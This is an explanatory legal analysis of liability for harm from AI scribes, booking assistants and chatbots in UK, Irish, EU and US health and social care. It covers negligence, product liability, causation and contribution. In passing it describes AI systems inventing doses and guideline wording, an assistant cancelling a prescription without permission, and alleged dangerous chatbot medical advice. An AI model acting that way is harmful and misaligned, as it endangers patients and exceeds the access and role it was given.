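The 2014 regulations that the CQC enforces require a care home or home-care agency to keep an accurate, complete and up-to-date record of each person's care, including decisions about it. The provider must also assess risks to the people it cares for, do what is reasonably practicable to reduce those risks, and have enough competent, trained staff. A home that lets an AI scribe write care plans unchecked could therefore breach the regulations even if nobody is harmed, and it could not excuse an inaccurate plan by blaming the vendor.

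The CQC can issue a warning, restrict what a provider does or cancel its registration. It can prosecute a provider whose unsafe care causes avoidable harm. It cannot award the resident compensation, though a critical inspection report would help her negligence claim.

Providers also have a duty of candour. After a serious injury, as defined in the regulations, the home must tell the resident or her representative, apologise, and give a true account of everything it knows about the incident. If the manager knows that the scribe invented "walks unaided", the account must include that. The resident's family may have no other way to learn that AI was involved, because the plan looks like any other. The duty is less help to the man who lost his evening visits, because losing support is not in itself an injury.

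Since 2023 the CQC has also assessed how well councils carry out their duties to adults under the Care Act. Ofsted inspects councils' services for children.

### Ireland's national guidance

Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) has issued national guidance on AI for all health and social care services, so a nursing home and a hospital work from the same document. HIQA consulted on its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in January and published the final version in July, according to O'Shea's *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare* (2026). The guidance's four principles are accountability, human rights, safety and wellbeing, and responsiveness. HIQA treats accountability as the foundation and expects services to have clear lines of accountability wherever they use AI.

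Critics of HIQA's draft objected that it omitted liability. HIQA's announcement of the final version mentions topics such as governance, transparency and public engagement, but not liability. Leaving liability to the courts is defensible, because HIQA sets standards and does not decide who pays damages. But a nursing home manager named as the accountable person for an AI scribe might assume that she is also personally liable for any harm. A sentence or two explaining the difference would probably reassure her more than another principle would.

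The EU's AI Act also covers Irish services. Its list of high-risk systems includes any AI intended to help public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw essential services. An AI scribe sold as a tool for recommending care hours could well count as high-risk, though the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

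## The companies that build and supply the system

The patient in the apixaban case has little reason to sue the companies behind the scribe as long as the surgery is liable and an NHS scheme will pay. She would need to sue them if even a careful GP would have missed the error, because the surgery might then owe her nothing. Someone who follows a public chatbot's advice at home usually has nobody to sue except the companies behind the chatbot.

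### A duty to a patient the vendor never meets

A company can owe a duty of care to someone it has never dealt with. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with the seller or the manufacturer. The House of Lords decided that the manufacturer owed her a duty if her account was true, because it had sent out a sealed, opaque bottle that nobody could reasonably examine before she drank from it.

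A GP's review of a scribe's draft relieves the application developer of any duty to the patient only if the developer had good reason to expect the review to catch the fault. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), a man developed severe dermatitis from woollen underwear that still contained chemicals from the factory. Washing it first might have removed them, but the manufacturer was liable because it had no reason to expect customers to do that.

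According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Legal Statement takes a similar view of a tool that reads scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. On that test, a scribe's developer faces a greater risk of liability for an altered digit in a list of 14 drugs than for a halved dose under "Plan", which a doctor is more likely to notice. But a vendor that advertises how many minutes its scribe saves must expect doctors to read the drafts quickly, so the vendor will find it harder to rely on their review.

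The drafters also think a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it could discourage vendors from fixing faults. The firm notes some support in *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), where the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers of cryptocurrency software owed duties to the cryptocurrency's owners because they actively corrected bugs. The firm doesn't expect vendors to stop issuing fixes, because withholding one makes an injury more likely and could breach a duty that a court finds on other grounds.

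The model developer is further from the patient. The drafters think it unlikely to owe a duty over uses that it could not foresee or that nobody had tested sufficiently, because a general model has so many possible uses. This reasoning may protect model developers less in health care than in other fields. A developer that knowingly sells access to a company that makes AI scribes, or that advertises its model's results on medical questions, has plainly foreseen clinical use. Its better argument is that it expected the application developer to test the finished product.

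Application developers are therefore the more likely defendants. A&O Shearman describe them as the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable for faults in a model whose developer has excluded liability by contract. Such a contract does not bind the patient, who can sue any company that owed her a duty. Suing a foreign company may be slow, though. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, warns that arguments over which country's courts should hear a case are often a major problem in product liability claims.

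A vendor's position is also different if staff misuse the system. The drafters compare the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit crimes with its knives but is not normally responsible for them. They think a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. A GP who types "list likely causes of the bruising" into a scribe is not a bad actor in this sense, but the vendor's power to prevent misuse is still relevant. A vendor that runs the scribe on its own servers can usually block such requests, while a knife manufacturer has no control over a knife after selling it.

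### Why the Legal Statement links liability to autonomy

The drafters consider a developer or operator "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

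Taken literally, that would make vendors liable without fault, which contradicts the Statement's general view that people who build or use AI are liable to strangers only if they were negligent. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* discusses the point under causation, where it makes more sense. A free and informed decision by another person can break the causal link between a company's carelessness and an injury. If an AI scribe drafts a change of dose and a GP knowingly approves it, the vendor can point to the GP's decision. If a booking assistant cancels a prescription by itself, the vendor has no such decision to point to. The patient must still prove that the vendor was careless, for example in letting the assistant reach the prescribing system.

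Greater autonomy can also help a vendor avoid liability. The drafters accept that systems made up of several AI agents can behave unpredictably, and that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law. A vendor might then claim that it could not have foreseen what its product did. The patient would answer that the vendor knew the product was unpredictable and still gave it access to her prescriptions.

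### Whether the vendor could have foreseen the suggestion

A court would not require anyone to have predicted that this scribe would halve this patient's apixaban dose in a note about her knee, and nobody could have. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. An eight-year-old boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover compensation because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

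The outcome therefore depends on how broadly the court describes the event. The vendor would call it an unprompted change to the dose of a blood thinner, while the patient would call it a treatment that nobody had discussed. Her description matches what the Ontario tests found and what the MHRA already warns about, so by 2026 a vendor could not credibly call an unsanctioned suggestion unforeseeable.

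A court must judge the vendor by what it should have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after operations in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Nobody then knew this could happen, so the hospital was not negligent. A company that released a scribe in early 2023 would have had a better excuse than one that released the same product three years later. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* raises the question of whether a reasonable programmer could have predicted how the system failed. A reasonable programmer would presumably have tested a scribe on recordings of consultations and read the notes it produced.

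Even if the suggestion was foreseeable, the vendor may have taken reasonable care to prevent it. TORTUS's filter more than halved the proportion of faulty passages in its notes but did not eliminate them. The surgery and the GP had the same public warnings as the vendor, so the vendor can argue that it was entitled to expect them to be careful.

A patient also cannot infer carelessness from the fault as easily as the claimant in *Grant* could. Chemicals left in a garment probably mean that somebody at the factory made a mistake, but a language model can invent a treatment even if everyone who worked on it was careful. The patient therefore has to identify a decision that a reasonable developer would not have made, such as letting the scribe write freely under "Plan", leaving out a check that flags lines with no match in the transcript, or switching to a new model without testing it. Vendors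 may have good reasons for some of these decisions. For example, a filter that removes invented plans might also remove genuine ones.

### Whether software is a product in Britain

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. The Act makes a producer liable for death, personal injury and some damage to private property caused by a defective product, and the producer cannot exclude that liability by contract. "Producer" includes the manufacturer, and a company that puts its own brand on the product or imports it into the United Kingdom has similar liability. A surgery that only uses a scribe does not fall into any of these categories.

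The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. The Legal Statement interprets this as generally covering AI only if it is part of a physical product, not if it is supplied purely as software or as a service. On this reading, a scribe inside a recording device sold to the surgery is part of a product, but the same scribe in a web browser is not. *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a contract dispute about a faulty program that caused a council to set its local tax too low, gives this view some support. One judge in the Court of Appeal thought that a disk containing a program counted as goods but the program itself did not, although he didn't need to decide the point.

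Lawyers who favour a wider reading can point to the 1985 European directive that the Act implemented. In 1988 the European Commission told the European Parliament that the directive applied to software. In 2021, in a case referred by the UK Supreme Court, the EU's Court of Justice held that downloaded software with a permanent licence could be "goods" under a different law, which protects commercial agents. It also seems arbitrary for an injured patient's rights to depend on whether the software was supplied on a disk or downloaded.

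The narrower reading is still more likely to prevail. Parliament expressly included electricity, which suggests that it did not think "goods" already covered intangible things. Most surgeries also pay for a scribe by subscription, so even the 2021 ruling would be of limited help.

A vendor could also object that the harm came from information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. English courts need not follow the ruling, and a scribe differs from a newspaper column because it generated the wrong dose itself, whereas the newspaper reproduced advice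 that someone had written. The scribe is more like a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature, where the reading is information but also a sign that the thermometer doesn't work.

If the scribe is a product, the patient must show that it was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The court would consider its marketing, its warnings and what the producer could reasonably expect people to do with it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which. The judge held that infected blood was defective because the public had not accepted the risk of infection, and he refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided that risk.

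The vendor knows that some notes will contain an invented treatment but not which ones, just as the supplier in the blood case knew that some bags would be infected but not which. The Act provides a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not enable a producer to discover the defect. The judge in the blood case rejected that defence because the general risk was known, and on his reasoning it would fail here too. But the judges in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018) were more willing to consider a product's benefits and whether a safer design was practicable. Under their approach, the vendor could rely on the time scribes save and the difficulty of preventing every invention, and the patient would have to point to a feasible safer design, such as one with a filter.

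If the Act treats the model as a component, its developer has another defence. The model developer is not liable if the defect was wholly due to the design of the finished product, or to the model developer following the application developer's instructions. The application developer chose the "Plan" heading, but the tendency to invent a plan came from the model, so this defence would probably be hard to establish.

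The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. *Product liability* provisionally proposes to define products to include software and AI, however a company delivers them. The Commission's consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and it expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a new law. Unless that law applied to past injuries, which would be unusual, the patient in the apixaban case would have to rely on the Act as it stands.

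APIL identifies three difficulties that a new definition would not solve. A claimant cannot easily prove a defect in software she has no access to, especially before starting a court case. An update might change a product so much that its original maker is no longer responsible. It is also unclear whether the time limit on claims, normally ten years from when the producer supplied the product, would run from the supply of the original software or from the update that caused the harm. The Law Commission is consulting on all three problems.

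### The European Union's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, and its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems people use over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than originally worded, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It does not cover information as such, so printing bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. It also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

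Suppose the apixaban incident happened in an EU country that had put the directive into national law, and the vendor launched its scribe in January 2027. The patient could claim against the application developer as the manufacturer, and perhaps against the model developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. Neither could reduce its liability to her by blaming the GP, although either could seek a contribution from others afterwards.

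A court deciding whether the scribe was defective would have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A GP skimming a draft at the end of an eleven-hour day is similar, so the vendor could not simply assume that doctors would read every word. Using the scribe to decide which callers needed an ambulance would be harder to count as foreseeable, unless the vendor knew that surgeries did this.

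The court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This suits a product that keeps adjusting itself, but most scribes probably don't learn from each consultation and instead change when a vendor updates the software or replaces the model.

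The directive bases liability for those changes on whether the manufacturer still controls the product. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from an update within its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. A vendor that hosts its own scribe keeps control for as long as surgeries use it. If an update makes the scribe start suggesting doses, the vendor cannot avoid liability by proving that the original version was safe.

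#### Evidence and presumptions

Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to make the evidence understandable. Reed Smith note that a company may therefore have to organise and explain its evidence as well as hand it over, and that Belgium's government accepts this goes further than the country's existing rules.

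The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the court must presume some of these in certain circumstances.

| If the claimant shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
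| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the apixaban case, the patient might call the invented dose an obvious malfunction, since a note-taker should not make up treatment. The vendor would reply that every language model sometimes invents material, so the product was working normally. The presumption in the last row may be more useful to her, because nobody may be able to explain why the model wrote that line. She would still have to show that a defect was likely. A single bad note might not be enough, but an audit that found invented plans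 in many other notes would help.

The presumptions would help less with the medical question. A stroke is the kind of harm that too low a dose of a blood thinner typically causes, but some patients have strokes on the full dose, and the company could use that fact to rebut the presumption.

#### Changing someone else's product

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what counts as a substantial modification. If they don't, a change is substantial when it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

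A reseller that adds instructions to a certified note-taking scribe so that it recommends doses, then sells it to surgeries, is probably liable for the recommendations as a manufacturer, because it has changed the product's purpose and created a new hazard. A hospital that makes the same change for its own wards might also be liable, depending on whether its own use counts as putting the modified product into service. A GP who types one request for a dose has not modified the product.

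If the original vendor makes a substantial change, the updated scribe counts as newly supplied. A scribe launched in 2025 could therefore come under the directive if a 2027 update gives it a diagnostic function.

#### Which countries have enacted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had prepared drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest advanced. Seven, including France and Ireland, were at an earlier stage. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have caught up during the autumn.

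A delay matters because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A patient in Spain could therefore have a weaker claim than one in Hungary over the same software.

National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. The directive lets each country decide whether manufacturers can use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland does not allow it. Finland and Sweden also propose making it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption about technical complexity. Reed Smith think courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

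A similar gap could open within the United Kingdom, because Northern Ireland is also due to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Product Liability reform* points out that the Law Commission's terms of reference do not mention this. A patient in Belfast could then have a product liability claim against a scribe's vendor that a patient in London would not have.

### American product liability

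American courts have dealt with more injuries involving software, though few involved AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University analysed 51 court decisions about physical injuries in which software had played a part. The cases concerned programs that hospitals used to manage care, programs that doctors consulted for advice, and software inside medical devices. Patients often struggled to identify a specific design fault in a complex program. The decisions show how judges reasoned about older software, but not how often patients win, because most claims settle or end without a published decision.

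American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University gives the example of an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another.

US courts, like those in Europe, have tried to separate a product from the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software might be one if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought after the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability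 claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the chats.

That distinction is difficult to apply to medical advice. If a booking assistant tells a patient to skip a tablet, the words express an idea, but the patient can also complain that the design let the assistant answer questions about tablets. Her claim would be stronger if she based it on the lack of a control to block such answers, because the vendor chose whether to include one. Product liability may therefore suit claims about a system that exceeded its role particularly well.

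Duffourc sees a more basic difficulty in deciding whether AI is defective, because it lacks the fixed condition that a court can examine in a traditional product, such as a crack in a bottle. AI has what she calls "behavior", and the law has standards for the behaviour of people but not of products. The same version of an AI scribe may write an accurate note one day and invent a treatment the next. A court would have to decide how often this can happen before the scribe counts as defective, and there is no accepted rate.

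#### Design and warnings

A claimant in the United States usually argues that the design was unsafe, that the warnings were inadequate, or both. In many states, a design claim requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an AI scribe, the alternative might be a version that highlights any treatment in the note that is missing from the transcript. The claimant would need an expert to show that this was feasible at the time and would have caught the error without making the product much less useful.

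The learned intermediary rule could limit a claim that a vendor failed to warn of a risk. Under this rule, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or medical device normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor weighs the risks and decides on the treatment. If courts extend the rule to AI scribes, a vendor that adequately warned the GP would not have to warn the woman with the painful knee. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" might not be adequate. The GP would know what to look for if the vendor warned that the scribe sometimes adds treatment nobody discussed.

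The rule does not protect a vendor from a claim about design. It also makes little sense for a chatbot that advises people directly, because no doctor stands between the company and the user.

#### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to operators and staff as well as vendors. If a booking assistant cancels a prescription without permission, neither the vendor nor the clinic can defend against the patient's claim by arguing that the assistant acted on its own.

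The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so a defendant can present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. For example, the clinic could argue that the vendor gave the assistant access to prescriptions without telling anyone, and the vendor could argue that the clinic switched that access on.

The California rule may have little practical effect, because courts were unlikely to accept autonomy as a complete defence anyway. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a similar argument without any special law. Removing the argument at the start could still save a claimant time and expense. However, a vendor could still try to present much of the same evidence when arguing about foreseeability, and judges will have to decide when that amounts to the prohibited defence.

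### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT put him off getting medical help for warning symptoms, and that he then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he accuses the company of putting user engagement and profit ahead of public safety. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. No court seems to have ruled on the claim.

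OpenAI's response about the product's intended purpose may not be enough, because a court can consider whether ChatGPT's design was reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, which could include asking whether a symptom is serious. Winters still has to prove what he told the chatbot, what it replied and that he would otherwise have sought treatment in time to avoid the embolism or reduce the harm. An answer that dismissed breathlessness and chest pain would be strong evidence for him, while repeated advice to see a doctor would be strong evidence for OpenAI. California courts can reduce a claimant's damages if his own carelessness contributed to the injury.

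Winters also argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. Another lawsuit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Both claims are allegations, and neither report establishes that the advice caused the harm.

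The unlicensed practice argument is an attempt to define a role for a general-purpose chatbot using licensing law, which already reserves diagnosis and treatment for qualified people. The argument could help the claimant in California, where breaking a law meant to prevent a particular kind of injury can create a presumption of negligence. He would have to show that OpenAI itself practised medicine, since software cannot hold a licence or commit an offence. He would also have to distinguish medical practice from the general health information that anyone may publish.

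A missing licence does not by itself show that the advice was bad. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a woman, who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the lack of a licence was not evidence of negligence, because it did not show that the treatment had been unskilful. The state later changed this rule by statute. California courts need not follow the decision, but OpenAI could likewise argue that a licensed doctor might have given identical advice, and that the claimant must show what was wrong with it.

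State governments have brought broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

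An attorney general who sues over misleading safety claims may not have to prove that a specific answer made a specific person ill, which is likely to be the hardest part of Winters's case. Such suits usually seek penalties and orders to change a company's conduct, so a win would not necessarily compensate anyone ChatGPT had advised badly. The suits could still help people like Winters if the states obtained and published internal records showing what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's medical advice.

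## Proving the cause and dividing the loss

The patient in the apixaban case has to prove different things against each party she sues. Against the GP, she needs to show what would have happened if the GP had read the draft, but not why the scribe wrote the line. The GP would have deleted the line, her colleague would have left the prescription alone, and the patient would have gone on taking the full dose. The only difficult question is the medical one of whether the full dose would probably have prevented the stroke.

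A claim against the application developer depends on what better software would have done. If the patient complains that the developer left out a check for lines with no match in the transcript, the patient has to prove that the check would probably have flagged this line and that the GP would then have removed it.

### When the output does not repeat

An expert who plays the same recording to the same AI scribe may get a perfect note, because the system picks its words partly at random. One run therefore reveals very little. The Legal Statement expects experts to experiment on a larger scale. They might change the prompts and compare the results (Mills & Reeve), or run simulations with and without particular guardrails (A&O Shearman).

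Suppose an expert runs the recording through the scribe 1,000 times, and an invented change of dose appears in 30 of the notes. With the missing check switched on, it appears in three. The check stops nine in ten of these errors, so it would probably have stopped this one. A weaker precaution could leave the patient without a claim. TORTUS's filter cut the proportion of faulty passages by about 55%, but if a filter would have stopped only 45% of these errors, the patient could not show that it would probably have helped her, however careless the vendor was to leave it out.

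The uncertainties also build up. If there is a 55% chance that a filter would have caught the line and a 60% chance that the full dose would have prevented the stroke, the chance of both is only 33%. English courts usually decide each disputed fact separately and treat whatever is more likely than not as certain, so the patient could still win. But judges are wary of deciding an individual case on statistics alone and would want other evidence about this particular note.

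These experiments need the version of the scribe that wrote the note, which nobody can run once the model developer retires the model behind it. Clyde & Co see a similar difficulty when the complaint is that a clinician misused AI or failed to use it, because it may be hard to establish what the system would have produced if used properly. A court can draw inferences against a defendant who should have kept the evidence, but it does not have to.

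Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Legal Statement, told the Law Gazette that any gap in liability over causation is more theoretical than real, because courts have resolved hard cases before. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) was less confident about the draft, warning in its response *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that a law firm taking on such a case would take a very large risk, so injured people would struggle to find a lawyer. Both may be right, because a judge could probably find a fair answer for a patient at trial, but a £20,000 claim that needs two experts and a thousand simulations is unlikely to reach trial.

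### Several causes of one injury

The "but for" test can give an absurd result when several parties are at fault. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the Statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI. Both carelessly discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. The difficulty is clearest if there is a third plant and any two discharges would be enough to cross the threshold. Each plant can then truthfully argue that the harm would have happened without it.

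In that situation a court can hold each party liable for making a material contribution to the damage. English courts already use this principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence claims. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally, and the drafters see no reason it could not apply to AI. For example, a patient on apixaban might bleed after a scribe doubles her dose, a prescribing tool misses an interaction with another drug, and a booking assistant tells her to take ibuprofen. If any two of these errors would have caused the bleed, the principle allows a court to hold all three parties liable.

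It may do less for the woman who had the stroke, because her heart condition could also have caused the stroke. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), a patient weakened by both poor hospital care and pancreatitis choked on her vomit and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable because its carelessness had contributed to her weakness. The stroke patient would need similar evidence that the low dose helped this clot to form. Evidence that the dose made a clot more likely would probably not be enough. In 1988 the House of Lords set aside the baby's award in *Wilsher* because excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes of his damaged eyesight.

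The courts made an exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and it was scientifically impossible to establish whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. The drafters think courts might do something similar for AI if causation were systematically impossible to prove. Suppose two AI tools write to the same patient record and nobody can tell which of them invented a dose. This resembles *Fairchild*, except that the uncertainty comes from a missing log rather than the limits of science. A court would more likely resolve that uncertainty against whoever should have kept the log.

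### Whether the GP's approval breaks the chain

No English court seems to have decided whether a doctor's signature breaks the causal link between an AI scribe vendor's error and a patient's injury. Cases about successive mistakes suggest that a careless signature usually would not. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a bank employee tripped on the bank's premises and injured her knee, and a surgeon then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal held the bank partly responsible for the amputation because medical treatment normally has to be grossly negligent to break the causal link. It made the bank pay 25% of the loss from the amputation and the NHS trust 75%.

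The vendor's position is arguably weaker than the bank's. The bank had no particular reason to expect a surgeon's mistake, but a vendor that sells its scribe as a way to save time should expect doctors to skim drafts. The vendor would have a better argument if it had told the surgery about this exact fault and the GP had kept signing drafts unread.

The vendor's argument is also stronger if the GP reads the line and keeps it for clinical reasons. Shiyi Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, constructs a case that falls in between. An 82-year-old patient weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, so he meets all three criteria for a lower dose of apixaban. The software recommends the full dose and supports it with invented guideline wording. A busy cardiologist finds the reasoning convincing and approves the dose, and the patient bleeds severely. The cardiologist made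 the decision, but it was not an informed one because the software had supplied false information. The causal link to the vendor probably remains, although most of the blame could still fall on a specialist who did not check three figures against the prescribing information.

A vendor might instead argue that the system broke the chain of causation by learning to behave in a way nobody had programmed. APIL urged the drafters not to accept this argument, because it would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. The argument is weak for most AI scribes, since they change only when a company updates them.

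### The records that settle the dispute

Five records from the day of the appointment would settle most of these questions.

| Record | What it can establish | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the recording or transcript, and anything the GP typed | Whether anyone discussed the dose | Application developer |
| Output: the first draft, before any changes | Whether the scribe or a person wrote the line | Application developer |
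| Version: the model, standing instructions, settings and filters | Whether an update introduced the fault, and what an expert must use to test it | Both vendors |
| Edits: each change to the draft | What the GP noticed | Surgery or application developer |
| Approval: who signed, when, and how long the draft was open | Whether anyone could have read it | Surgery |

If the GP corrected a spelling mistake in the line above the invented dose, she had evidently looked at that part of the note. She cannot have read 300 words if the draft was open for nine seconds. The signed note alone would not establish either fact, or even that the scribe wrote the dose.

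Shiyi Xu proposes an audit trail that would also record any documents the software retrieved and use cryptography to make any alteration detectable. The proposal is untested. Enyo Law add the vendor's test results and model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. These reveal little about a particular appointment, but they can show what the vendor knew.

Keeping all this conflicts with privacy. Some scribes delete the recording once the doctor has approved the note, but an injured adult normally has three years to start a claim, and a defendant who pays compensation then has two more years to seek a contribution. A surgery could reduce the conflict by keeping the first draft and the transcript in the patient's record and letting the vendor delete the audio.

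Vendors do not always benefit from good records. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello observes that a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove what the opaque model did. An operator that wants these records should therefore require them in its contract with the vendor.

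### Contribution under the 1978 Act

In English law, parties liable for the same indivisible injury are jointly and severally liable, which means each is liable to the patient for all of it. The patient can collect the full sum from any of them but cannot collect it twice. The party that pays can then claim a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

Suppose NHS Resolution settles the patient's claim on behalf of the surgery and wants the vendor to share the cost. The surgery does not need a contract with the vendor. The Act allows a claim even when the other party at fault owes the defendant no duty, a situation that CMS's *Obtaining a contribution towards another's losses* considers. The claim depends on whether the patient could have won compensation from the vendor. If the vendor owed her no duty, or was not careless and had no product liability,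 it owes no contribution, however much its software had to do with the stroke.

The surgery therefore has to prove the case against the vendor that the patient was able to avoid. It must show what the vendor did wrong and that this caused the stroke, with the same difficulties over experiments and missing versions. It probably has more money for experts than the patient, and after a genuine settlement it need not prove that it was itself liable, as long as the facts the patient alleged would have made it liable. But if the patient has already sued the vendor and lost, the court's findings in the vendor's favour bind the surgery.

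The court sets a share, from nothing to the whole sum, that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage. A trust that was liable only because it could not delegate its duty, and had done nothing wrong itself, might recover everything from a careless vendor. The vendor never has to contribute more than the patient could have recovered from it.

### Who pays the £500,000

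Leaving aside legal costs, suppose the patient's damages are £500,000 and the operator and the vendor are equally at fault. The patient sues the operator, which pays what it owes her and then claims what it can from the vendor.

| Vendor's position | Patient receives | Operator bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, with no cap | £500,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| Solvent, with its liability to the operator capped at £100,000 | £500,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
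| Insolvent and uninsured | £500,000 | £500,000 | £0 |
| Owed the patient nothing | £500,000 | £500,000 | £0 |
| Insolvent and uninsured, where each party is liable only for its own share | £250,000 | £250,000 | £0 |

The cap costs the operator £150,000 but does not affect the patient, who never agreed to it. It also might not protect the vendor if she sued the vendor instead, because it limits only what the vendor owes the operator. The vendor would then owe her the full £500,000 and could claim half from the operator, so each would bear £250,000. A well-advised vendor would therefore also have the operator promise to reimburse it for anything above £100,000.

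An insolvent vendor may still pay something. If its liquidator distributes five pence in the pound, the operator gets £12,500 of the £250,000 it is owed. If the vendor had insurance, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets the operator claim directly from the insurer.

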